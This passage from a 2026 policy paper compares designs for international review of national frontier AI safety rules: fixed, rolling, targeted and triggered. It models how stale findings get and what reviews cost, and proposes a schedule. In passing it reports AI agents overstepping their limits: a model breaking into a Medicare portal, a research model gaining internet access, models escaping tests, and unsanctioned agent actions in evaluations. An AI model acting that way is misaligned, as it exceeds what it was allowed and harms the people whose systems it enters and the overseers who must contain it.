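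Anthropic continued to publish until September, when *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covered a fourth case. A review body that relied on public information could have started on 30 July. It might have used a database such as the OECD's incident monitor, which lists the Anthropic incidents under the entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). But the monitor draws on news coverage, so it can't warn of an incident before the press reports it. The entry's text is also AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.

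Governments that test models themselves don't have to wait for a company to provide evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten of its own evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues, so it had the evidence first.

### OpenAI's pause

On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause overlapped with the public row over Medicare.

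OpenAI knew of the model's internet access first, and there is no clear public record of when any government learned of it. It is doubtful that any rule required OpenAI to report the access, because it might have been a near miss, which neither SB 53 nor the EU Act requires companies to report. California could have learned of it from the summaries of internal risk that developers normally send every three months, but a summary could easily arrive after the pause had ended.

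Eleven days is too short to arrange a visit by borrowed experts, but permanent staff could have held a call with OpenAI and the US government during the pause. A later visit would still have been useful because OpenAI changed its rules after the incident. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and reviewers could check whether any public authority has verified this.

### The European Commission's questions

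The Commission's case is different because it knew early and had strong powers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) shows that Commission officials were already commenting on both companies' incidents on 31 July. Two days later, the Commission could legally demand documents from developers and fine them.

The Commission's first formal questions became public on 9 October, ten weeks after those comments, when dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, explains that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The AI Office asked about security, outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and whether the breaches had affected any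 organisations in the EU.

The next step took at least another eight weeks. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a spokesperson as saying that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. By then, more than four months after its officials had first commented on the incidents, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

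Some of this delay was deliberate. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports that the AI Office prefers to hold technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers only when these fail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that those powers are also meant to escalate, starting with requests for information. Limited staffing probably contributed too, since The Next Web puts the responsible unit at 36 people.

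It was also unclear whether the Act covered the two summer incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market and both happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, the Commission may treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act extends to such research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is debatable whether an unplanned escape counts as such testing.

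An international review of the EU's rules could have begun in early August, when both the incidents and the new powers were public. Reviewers could have asked straight away whether the exemption covered escaped models, without needing the companies' confidential documents. An answer by September might have helped other governments that were drafting similar laws.

### Where the time went

No schedule exists for reviewing national frontier AI rules, so the timing of reviews did not cause these delays. Frequent reviews would not have revealed the incidents much sooner. If foreign experts had been in Canberra for a three-week review on 19 June, the agent would have broken into the portal during their visit, and neither they nor their hosts would have known.

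The longest delays in the Medicare and Anthropic cases came before the developers noticed what their own models had done. In the Medicare case, notification took up most of the remaining time. The Commission's delay was in deciding what to do with information it already had. A triggered review could not have helped the developers notice sooner, since there was nothing to trigger it. It could have put pressure on the Commission to settle the legal question faster.

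Regular reviews could still have reduced some of the delay by checking the arrangements beforehand. A team that visited the United States in 2025 could have pointed out that no rule required developers to search their logs for escaped agents or warn foreign victims. A team in Australia could have asked which address a foreign AI company should write to after an incident and who reads the messages at night.

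## How fixed, rolling, targeted and triggered reviews compare

Scheduled reviews can check a country's arrangements before an incident, and triggered reviews can respond after one. A body with limited staff has to decide how much of each to do. The right balance depends on what a review costs, how often countries let their rules lapse, how quickly anyone notices and how much damage happens in the meantime.

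The bodies covered so far combine four designs: fixed reviews such as FATF's round, rolling reviews such as ICAO's, targeted reviews such as FATF's on crypto, and triggered reviews such as the European stress tests.

### How old the findings get

If T is the cycle length (to leave c free for cost) and D is the reporting delay, the formulas from the first Arvenia example give findings an average age of D + T/2 and a maximum age of T + D. Engineers measure the age of sensor data in the same way. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes how the age of a monitor's latest update follows a sawtooth pattern, rising steadily until a new update arrives, then dropping and rising again.

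FATF fixes the version of the standard used for a rating earlier than it fixes the facts, so the two have different ages. T is 72 months for both. For the standard, D is about 16.5 months, so the version used is 52.5 months old on average and 88.5 months old at most. For the facts, D is about eight months, so they are 44 months old on average and 80 months old at most.

The follow-up report after three years lowers these figures for technical compliance. Under FATF's procedures, the country submits its material six to eight months before the follow-up plenary, and the experts consider the laws in force at that deadline. The new findings are therefore eight or nine months old when they are published, and they age for another three years until the next full evaluation. Over the six years, the standard behind an updated technical rating is about 30 months old on average and at most 52.5 months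 old.

That is almost as good as halving the cycle, but only for some ratings. Experts re-examine a country's compliance with a Recommendation if FATF has changed the text, or if the country has improved on a poor rating and asks for a better one. A country that has weakened its law since getting a good rating has no reason to ask. Effectiveness ratings normally don't change until the next full evaluation.

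The table puts the main cases on one scale, in months. "At least" means that the figure leaves out the reporting delay.

| Review | Cycle length | Reporting delay | Average age | Oldest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FATF evaluation, facts | 72 | 8 | 44 | 80 |
| FATF evaluation, standard | 72 | 16.5 | 52.5 | 88.5 |
| FATF technical ratings updated at follow-up, standard | About 36 | 16.5, then 8 or 9 | About 30 | 52.5 |
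| FATF's yearly crypto survey | 12 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| ICAO full audits, at the 2022–2024 pace | 192 | – | At least 96 | At least 192 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 36 | 7 | 25 | 43 |
| IMF consultation, yearly cycle | 12 | – | At least 6 | At least 12 |
| WTO, four largest traders | 36 | – | At least 18 | At least 36 |
| WTO, smallest traders | 84 | – | At least 42 | At least 84 |
| UN corruption review, longest gap on criminal law | 240 | – | At least 120 | At least 240 |
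| UN human rights review | 54 | – | At least 27 | At least 54 |

The newest findings come from the IMF, which has a large permanent staff, and from FATF's crypto survey, which nobody checks. ICAO has some of the oldest findings, although its off-site checks and shorter missions update some of them between full reviews. The table omits the European stress tests because they had no cycle.

The averages in the table hold only if the reviews are evenly spaced. If they are not, and the delay is the same each time, the formula that Yates and colleagues give for the average age becomes:

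average age = D + (average of the squared gaps) ÷ (2 × average gap)

FATF wants gaps of five to 11 years between reviews of a country. If half the gaps were five years and half were 11, the average gap would be eight years, but a country's latest report would on average be almost seven months older than under a steady eight-year cycle. This is because a random day is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one.

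Age is also an imperfect measure of how misleading a finding has become. Yates and colleagues point out that the damage from old information can level off in a stable system and grow exponentially in an unstable one. A finding about a regulator's legal powers is probably closer to the stable case. But if METR's doubling time of 131 days held, AI models could complete tasks about 3.6 times as long after eight months and 13 times as long after 16, so doubling the age of a finding about AI capabilities would much more than double its error.

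### The cheapest interval

Suppose a review costs c. Lapses, such as a repealed law or a regulator that stops reading incident reports, arise at a rate r, and each does damage h per unit of time until the next review. A lapse can begin at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts T/2. The total cost per unit of time is:

c/T + rhT/2

The first part falls as reviews become rarer, and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + rh/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

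T = √(2c/(rh))

The best interval between reviews halves if lapses become four times as frequent, if each lapse becomes four times as harmful, or if a review costs a quarter as much.

For example, suppose a review of Arvenia costs €600,000, its rules lapse once every four years on average, and each lapse does €1.2 million of damage a year. The best interval is then two years, which costs €300,000 a year in reviews and €300,000 in damage. A six-year cycle would cut review spending to €100,000 a year but raise the damage to €900,000. Yearly reviews would cost €600,000 and leave €150,000 of damage.

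Under the same formula, with one lapse every four years, a six-year cycle is the cheapest only if a year-long lapse does damage worth less than a quarter of the cost of one review. That might be true for a late statistical return, but it is hard to believe for a rule against severe AI risks.

Computer scientists use the same square-root formula to decide how often a long calculation should save its work. Cappello, Casanova and Robert (2009) derive it in *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* by weighing the time spent saving against the work lost in a crash. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) adds that the two losses are equal at the best interval, as they are for Arvenia, and that a delay in detecting errors does not change that interval.

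If the government repairs a lapse only when the report appears, a reporting delay likewise adds rhD to the damage, however often reviews take place. For Arvenia, an eight-month delay costs €200,000 a year, so halving it would save €100,000 a year without any extra reviews.

### When the formula fails

The formula holds only if lapses occur at a constant rate. Even for computers, *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) treats the result as a rough starting point for experiments, partly because real failure rates change. AI rules probably lapse faster the longer they go without an update, because capabilities move further from what the rules were written for. GlobalSpec's *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a textbook extract on inspecting machines, gives a condition under which the best intervals between inspections get shorter as a unit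 ages. Many parts that wear out meet this condition, and outdated rules may behave similarly.

The calculation also assumes that lapses begin independently of the review dates, which is reasonable for a machine but not for a government. A government that wants to weaken a law can wait until a review ends, and the lapse then lasts almost the full interval T. If every lapse were timed that way, the best interval would shrink by about 30%, to 17 months for Arvenia. Unannounced reviews would remove this advantage, but a visit that depends on a country's documents and officials is difficult to keep secret.

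The textbook model assumes that every check finds every failure and that someone repairs it at once, but neither assumption is safe here. If each review had a 50% chance of catching a lapse, the average lapse would last 1.5T instead of T/2, three times as long, and the best interval would fall to 58% of its original length. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves a more general version of this problem, for checks that can miss a failure and take time to carry out. But more frequent checks help only if a later one might catch what an earlier one missed, and the regular nuclear reviews before Fukushima left the same gaps open each time.

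Repairs can be slow too. Thailand took more than two years to resolve ICAO's safety concern. When repairs take that long, finding the problem a few months sooner makes only a modest difference.

The formula's biggest problem is that it doesn't account for irreversible harm. It treats damage as building up steadily and stopping when the reviewers find the lapse. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model while a licensing law is suspended, restoring the law a month later won't recover the copies. An average also treats one 12-month lapse the same as 12 one-month lapses, although the long one might give a company enough time to train and release a model.

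*Procedure to Establish Inspection Intervals of Regularly Maintained In-Service Units* (Mengert, Davin and Weinstock, 1996) describes a way to set inspection intervals for safety equipment without putting a price on failure. The method, developed for the US railroad regulator, limits the share of units that may be out of order at any time, such as to no more than 5% with 95% confidence. Inspectors then shorten or lengthen the interval according to how many failures they find. In an example with 12,000 light bulbs, the interval drops from 12 months to seven.

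A similar limit for countries would be much stricter than the cost formula. If each country's rules lapse once every four years, each country would need a review about every five months to keep the average share of countries in lapse below 5%. With an eight-month reporting delay, and governments that act only on the published report, even constant reviews would miss that limit, because the delay alone would keep about 17% of countries in lapse. The statistical method is designed for populations of more than 100 units, so it would not work for the few countries with frontier developers, though the members could still agree on a limit as a matter of policy.

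### Adding a trigger

Now suppose that a trigger catches a share q of lapses and starts a review after a delay t. The other lapses wait for the next scheduled review. The average time before a review is then about:

qt + (1 − q)T/2

With a trigger delay of three months, this gives the following averages, in months:

| Share of lapses the trigger catches | Six-year cycle | Two-year cycle | Yearly cycle |
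| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36 | 12 | 6 |
| 50% | 19.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

A six-year cycle with a trigger that catches 90% of lapses does almost as well as yearly reviews without a trigger. If the trigger catches only half, the average wait is more than three times as long. Missed lapses account for most of the waiting, so catching more lapses usually helps more than responding faster. On a six-year cycle with a trigger that catches 50% of lapses, cutting the response time from three months to one shortens the average wait by one month. Catching 60% instead shortens it by more than three.

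A trigger also allows more time between scheduled reviews. The optimal interval becomes √(2c/((1 − q)rh)), so catching three-quarters of lapses doubles it, from two years to four for Arvenia. *Impact of fault prediction on checkpointing strategies* (Aupy, Robert and colleagues, 2012) derives the same expression for computers that get advance warning of some crashes. Its simulations suggest that even a poor warning system can save a lot of time, and that catching more faults matters far more than avoiding false alarms. The comparison isn't exact, since a computer can save its work before a predicted crash, while a review usually starts after the rules have lapsed.

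Responding to a false alarm still uses up a review. A response is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the damage an early review would prevent, exceeds the cost of the review. On a six-year cycle, an early review of Arvenia would bring discovery forward by 33 months on average and prevent about €3.3 million of damage. At €600,000 a review, responding is worthwhile if at least 18% of alarms are real. On a two-year cycle, about 67% would have to be real, because the next scheduled review is sooner and an early one therefore prevents less damage.

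A single q can average over large differences between kinds of lapse, since outsiders notice a repealed law much more easily than a failure in practice. If a trigger catches 90% of repeals and 10% of failures in practice, the average wait on a six-year cycle is 6.3 months for repeals and 32.7 months for failures in practice. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is 19.5 months, the same as if the trigger caught half of all lapses of each kind.

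Choosing between a schedule and a trigger may not require an elaborate model. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) cites research on single structural components in which simple rules, such as inspecting at regular intervals or whenever the estimated risk passes a threshold, cost about as much as the mathematically best plan. Reviews of countries are harder to plan because countries share AI models and developers and can influence the estimate of their own risk.

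### How each design breaks down

Fixed schedules slip, as the UN's corruption reviews did, and a more ambitious schedule can make this worse. Yates and colleagues describe the same effect in computer networks, where a source that sends updates as fast as it can creates a queue, and the updates are old when they arrive. Sending fewer updates can make the information fresher. If a body starts 38 reviews a year and finishes 20, it has 36 waiting after two years, which is almost two years of work, and the countries' self-assessments go out of date while they wait.

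Rolling reviews depend on what governments report about themselves. ICAO keeps these answers out of its scores, which limits the harm when they are flattering. FATF relies on them more in its regular follow-up, where the Secretariat only summarises a well-rated country's self-assessment in a cover note. FATF does not publish this part because nobody has analysed it. Readers can mistake a new self-report for a recent finding, when it is only a new claim by the government. A government that has quietly stopped enforcing a rule is also the least likely to say so, so self-reports probably reveal few of the most serious lapses.

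Targeted reviews can miss countries that become important between checks. FATF normally reserves its faster track for weak performers that are FATF members, have a high income or have more than $10 billion in broad money, roughly cash plus bank deposits. It puts other weak performers in a pool and checks once a year whether they have crossed the threshold. FATF can also take a country out of the pool at any time, and the Secretariat reports on the risks in each pool country before every plenary. Similar safeguards would be sensible for AI, since a data centre that opened just after a yearly check could otherwise operate for almost a year before anyone reconsidered whether to target its country for review.

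Triggered reviews fail when nobody is willing to start one. Other governments have to notice the lapse, someone has to raise it, and the members usually have to agree to act. If they notice 90% of lapses, raise half of those and agree to act on half of those raised, then q, the share of lapses that trigger a review, is only 22.5%. On a six-year cycle with a three-month trigger delay, the average wait is then 28.6 months. Noticing every lapse would shorten the wait by less than a month, while acting automatically on every lapse raised would shorten it by more than seven months.

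FATF's rules make inaction easy because, under the faster track's procedures, a country's status stays the same if the plenary can't reach a consensus. The European rule on nuclear accidents is firmer, since it requires the country concerned to invite a review afterwards. An automatic trigger would need a clear definition of the event, which might leave out new kinds of danger.

### Whether a recent score predicts performance

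All these calculations assume that a recent finding is accurate. Covid-19 was an unusually good test of that assumption because many countries had recently had their preparedness for outbreaks assessed. The World Health Organization (WHO) offers its members a Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment with outside validation that covers 19 areas, including laboratories, surveillance and emergency response. Countries completed 96 evaluations between 2016 and 2019, so the scores were at most about four years old when the pandemic began. Four years is close to the average age of the facts in a FATF evaluation.

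In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) first looked at how quickly countries detected the virus. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported a case. The risk of importing the virus, based on air travel from China, explained about 63% of the differences in detection time once they excluded Nepal, an outlier. A model that included the WHO scores explained about as much, 66%. The scores did not predict deaths per million up to 1 July either. Each extra point was associated with a death rate 0.99 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.02), while each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate 10% higher.

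Later deaths followed a similar pattern. In *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) compared 91 countries three, six and 12 months into the pandemic, adjusting for factors such as age, access to health care and government restrictions. Countries with higher scores had more recorded Covid-19 deaths at three months (p = 0.02), but the relationship was not significant at six (p = 0.27) or 12 months (p = 0.19).

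The same scores tracked deaths from familiar diseases much more closely. Jain and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had significantly fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019, before the pandemic (p = 0.003). *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found the same contrast in 96 countries. Higher scores went with fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia (p = 0.016), but had no significant relationship with Covid-19 deaths per million by July 2021 (p = 0.137) or with the share of detected cases that ended in death (p = 0.418). They did go with more recorded infections (p = 0.016), probably because better-prepared countries tested more people.

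These three studies use mostly the same countries and scores, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. Countries with poor testing missed many Covid-19 deaths, which made them look more successful than they were. Fewer than half of WHO's members had volunteered for an evaluation, and those that had may differ from the rest.

The choice of period and countries can also change the result. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tested a different preparedness score, compiled by independent researchers, on the major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, higher-scoring countries had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher-scoring countries had lower death rates (−0.55). This finding is encouraging, but it is an exception. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether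 highly developed countries fared worse* notes that the index failed most published tests against the pandemic.

Together, the studies suggest that a preparedness score can be useful for known dangers but is much less informative about new ones. ICAO's experience with known dangers fits this, since countries with low audit scores had more accidents of kinds that aviation already understood. Frontier AI is closer to the pandemic, because new models can create dangers that the reviewers' questions don't cover.

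Jain and colleagues think part of the explanation is that the WHO evaluation mostly checks whether policies and systems exist, rather than how good they are or whether a country can expand them quickly in an emergency. The Medicare breach exposed a similar weakness in Australia. Reviewers would probably have given Services Australia credit for having a public address for receiving cybersecurity tips, without learning how slowly a warning sent there was passed on.

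## A review schedule for national AI safety obligations, and the objections to it

One body could use all four designs at once. Suppose an AI safety body has 40 member countries, eight of which have a frontier developer or a very large computing cluster. The schedule below shows one way it could divide its work, though other intervals and deadlines would be just as easy to defend.

### The schedule, part by part

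| Part | Who starts it | Evidence | Deadline | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full review of institutions, all 40 countries | Permanent staff, every five years | Laws, budgets, case files, interviews and a drill | 240 days after the visit | Ratings and a short list of actions |
| Desk check, eight countries | Permanent staff, every 1 May | Current rules and the regulator's recent records | 60 days | A short table for each country |
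| Trigger: serious incident | Permanent staff, after a notice from a government, developer or victim | The notice, logs and governments' answers | 3 days to warn members, 30 to report | A public note on which rules applied and where warnings got stuck |
| Trigger: repealed or suspended law | Permanent staff | The official text or court ruling | 5 days to flag the old rating, 45 to replace it | A new rating |
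| Trigger: capability threshold crossed | Technical panel | Results on tests that the annex names | 10 days to warn members, 30 more for answers | A table showing whose rules cover such models |
| Trigger: revised standard | Permanent staff, after each new annex | A statement from each country | 60 days | A table of gaps and dates for closing them |
| Technical annex to the standard | Technical panel, for 1 March and 1 September | Test results, incident notes and training data | Draft 60 days before | A new edition, even if nothing changes |

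A five-year interval between full reviews is tolerable because they cover legal powers, staffing and procedures, which change slowly. This schedule means eight reviews a year, which is within FATF's usual range. The 240-day delay matches FATF's usual delay.

In a new drill, the assessors would send the regulator an unannounced mock incident report from abroad and time how long it took to reach someone who could act on it. The World Internet Conference found that the lack of cross-border exercises was among the clearest gaps in its 24 countries. A drill in Canberra might have exposed the slow inbox before OpenAI wrote to it.

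The desk check would review documents, without a visit, and cover only obligations that go out of date quickly, such as compute thresholds, required tests and containment rules. Staff would also ask when the regulator received and answered its last ten incident reports, because dates are harder to fake than a "yes" on a survey. Countries would say by 30 April whether their rules met the March annex, and the results would come out by 30 June. The standard behind those results would then be four months old, while the standard behind a new FATF report is almost 17 months old.

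Countries would join the yearly group if they met published criteria, much as FATF chooses countries for its crypto table. One criterion could be having a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips. Builders usually announce a site that large well before it opens, so the staff could update the list twice a year.

The triggers would matter most between visits. If Arvenia repealed its AI safety law on 2 April 2029, the staff would mark its rating as out of date by 7 April and replace it by 17 May. Under FATF's rules, a new rating could take until February 2030. The incident trigger would also cover near misses and failures abroad, which the European nuclear clause leaves out.

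Dutch flood protection already combines scheduled reviews with triggers. According to IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report, the Dutch review their flood programme every 12 years, but start preparing long-term measures, such as levee work, as soon as monitoring shows that conditions have reached a preset signal level. An AI capability threshold should likewise be set below the level that regulators fear. The best open-weight model trails the closed ones by about three months, so a 40-day process would leave governments some time before anyone could download a model with the new capability.

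Each report would also carry an expiry notice. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from aviation certification, recommends that governance documents state which events end their validity, how long they can go without a new check, and who must start one. It finds that no current AI governance instrument does this, so by default they all remain valid indefinitely.

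The hardest question about the annex is who decides its contents. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares a small group of like-minded countries with a globally inclusive one. According to the paper, the small group does better on speed and expertise but worse on legitimacy, and is best suited to setting safety thresholds. Under this schedule, a panel from ten national testing institutes, including American and Chinese ones, would write the annex. It would take effect after 30 days unless more than half of the 40 members objected.

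The panel could update a compute threshold without the developers' most sensitive secrets. Trager and colleagues point out that regulators could estimate how efficient algorithms have become from the computation models used and their benchmark scores, without seeing the algorithms.

### The yearly workload

The estimate below uses invented but plausible figures. A full review takes 200 person-days, of which five borrowed assessors work 30 each and the permanent staff work the other 50. A desk check takes 25 person-days. The staff receive 12 alerts a year, spend five person-days screening each, and open a triggered review after four of them.

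| Task | Number a year | Person-days each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full reviews | 8 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Desk checks | 8 | 25 | 200 |
| Screening alerts | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Triggered reviews | 4 | 60 | 240 |
| Annex editions | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Reading countries' answers on the annex | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| All tasks | | | 2,380 |

Yearly full reviews of all 40 countries would take 8,000 person-days, plus 200 for the annex. The mixed schedule needs 29% of that total, or about 12 full-time people instead of 41. It would also require borrowing 40 assessors a year instead of 200, which probably matters more because assessors are scarce.

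For the eight countries in the yearly group, the cheaper schedule would give newer findings on the obligations that become outdated fastest. Desk-check results would be eight months old on average, according to the formulas for the age of a finding, compared with 14 months for findings from yearly full reviews, which take longer to write up. But the desk check is much shallower, and findings about institutions would be 38 months old on average under the cheaper schedule.

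A bad year, with 40 alerts and 20 triggered reviews, would raise the total to 3,480 person-days. The schedule would be harder to keep but still workable. The main difficulty would be having enough people free in the week an incident happened, so the body would need permanent staff for the triggers.

### Rules that schedule their own revision

The annex is an example of planned adaptation. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use this term only when a government commits in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that re-examination.

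McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives for revising regulations and found that only five met both conditions. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that agencies had kept any of these promises. Some agencies changed rules without collecting new evidence. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its own staff could not recall anyone using the studies to change a rule.

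The best case was the American air standard for fine particles, or soot. Since 1977 the law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind its main air standards every five years. Outside scientists check the agency's summary of the evidence before officials decide whether to change a standard. For soot, Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. As the evidence improved, the EPA stopped regulating all airborne particles together and concentrated first on those under 10 micrometres and later on those under 2.5, which do more harm. The agency often missed the five-year deadline, and some reviews began only after lawsuits.

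The process has survived a recent attempt to get around it. In 2024 the EPA cut the yearly limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The next administration asked a court to strike down the new limit, which would have let it avoid the normal repeal procedure. The court refused in June 2026 (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had challenged the limit, the court also held that the EPA may revise its standards between the five-yearly reviews without completing a full one. This resembles the schedule above, which combines fixed dates with triggers.

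The Food and Drug Administration had less success with drug safety, where it relied partly on doctors to report side effects after a drug went on sale. Busy doctors had to suspect that a treatment they had chosen was causing harm and then find time to report it. McCray and colleagues call this a weak form of planned adaptation, and its weakness became a public issue after drugs including the painkiller Vioxx were found to have serious side effects. AI incident reporting has a similar flaw, because it depends on developers looking for evidence against their own models.

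All five programmes separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. In aviation, Congress made the accident investigators fully independent in 1975, after a controversy over cargo doors that failed in flight. An AI body could copy this by letting the technical panel report that a threshold is out of date even when governments do not want to change it.

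### Objections to faster review

Governments in the yearly group will probably complain of unequal treatment. Dalip (2022), in *AMLi Guest Writer on the potential impact of FATF's revised methodology*, raises a similar concern about FATF's decision to review high-risk countries sooner, which could leave some countries with long gaps and others with a heavier burden. Published criteria would help, as they do at the WTO. If they were not enough, the body could also run desk checks on all 40 countries, which would take another 800 person-days. The schedule would still take less than 40% of the work of yearly full reviews. The harder problem is that the yearly group would include the United States and China, which could leave the review system.

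A government could abuse the triggers by reporting a rival over trivial incidents, or by persuading its allies to block a review of itself. To limit this, the permanent staff in this schedule screen every alert, and the first step, a warning that the country's old rating is out of date, needs no vote. The members could still reject a new rating, but the warning would stay. This works best when the trigger is the repeal of a law, because a repeal is easy to confirm. A capability threshold is more political, because the country whose company crosses it may dispute the test.

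Staff time is a more practical worry. Dalip points out that the officials who write reports for FATF often have to carry out the reforms too, so weaker countries can end up reporting constantly. Suppose a full review takes the reviewed country 300 person-days, a desk check takes ten, and each answer on the annex takes two. A country in the yearly group would then spend 74 person-days a year, or about 3% of the time of a regulator with 12 staff. Yearly full reviews would take more than 12%. A triggered review would still burden a small regulator, particularly if it arrived while the same staff were dealing with the incident.

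A faster review doesn't help if the standard is out of date, so the annex has fixed dates. But regulators still have to put a new standard into practice, which can take years. More than two years after the EPA tightened its soot limit, it had not officially named the areas that exceeded it, and a court had to set a deadline of 6 February 2027, according to Earthjustice's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*. Reviewers should therefore ask whether a regulator can adopt a new annex without waiting for parliament.

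Another answer is to write standards that take longer to become outdated. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026), a former chair of FATF's risk group, wants expert panels to judge AI companies and states by real-world outcomes, because detailed technical processes would be obsolete within months. This would help with goals such as keeping a model under test away from outside systems. It is less useful for rare disasters, where a good outcome may only mean that a country has been lucky so far.

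Some people will object that slow review guards against overreaction. The case for stability is reasonable, since companies need to plan and a regulator that keeps changing its rules loses credibility. But slow review also keeps old overreactions in place. The IRGC report describes how regulators once required extra metal in cast parts because they did not fully understand casting. Engineers understand it well now, but the requirement remains. Frequent review also doesn't require frequent change, because the panel can publish an annex that leaves every threshold the same.

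### Leaving capabilities to checks on companies

One rival view is that country reviews should examine only institutions, with capabilities left to separate checks on companies and models. Trager and colleagues come closest to this view. They propose certifying countries and having national regulators oversee developers, though their standards also include a compute threshold.

There are good reasons for this division. National regulators can act faster than a visiting team, and few borrowed assessors could judge a frontier model. It also means fewer people have access to secrets. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that even a national body with early access to every frontier lab's models would become a prime target for spies. An international body with the same access would probably be at least as tempting a target.

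Reviewers might give credit for institutions that do very little. Schwab and colleagues found 23 provisions that set up safety institutes, testing programmes and similar arrangements without requiring anyone to evaluate a model. To guard against this, reviewers could ask a regulator for its last three model evaluations and what it did about the results, which would not require access to the models.

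Checks on companies also have limits. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by Britain's AI Security Institute that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. They propose combining audits of models, security and company governance under an international network of safety institutes, which could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

The schedule above mostly follows the institutional view. Its reviewers never test a model, but they ask whether a country's rules cover new capabilities. If they didn't ask this, they could overlook an outdated threshold.

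### Direct verification

The other rival view is that peer review is too slow and too trusting for frontier AI, so inspectors should check chips and data centres directly. Its clearest advocates are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments should verify compliance "rather than relying on goodwill", because a country could gain an advantage by cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can trust that others are doing the same.

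In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. A small council could change the thresholds, which should be quicker than getting a body of 40 countries to revise them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

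Their argument is strong if the aim is to stop secret training runs. A government hiding one would not tell visiting assessors about it, and no version of the schedule above would reliably detect it.

But much of the technology for direct verification is not ready. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most other methods needed years of research. Developers could also split a large training run among many smaller data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

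The choice between peer review and verification depends largely on what countries have promised. Today's AI laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and inspectors who count chips learn little about whether a regulator reads those reports. In June 2026, an inspector at OpenAI's data centres could have confirmed that every chip was in place while the company's agent was breaking into the Medicare portal. If governments agreed to limit training itself, they would need inspectors, and peer reviewers could check whether each country's laws let those inspectors in.
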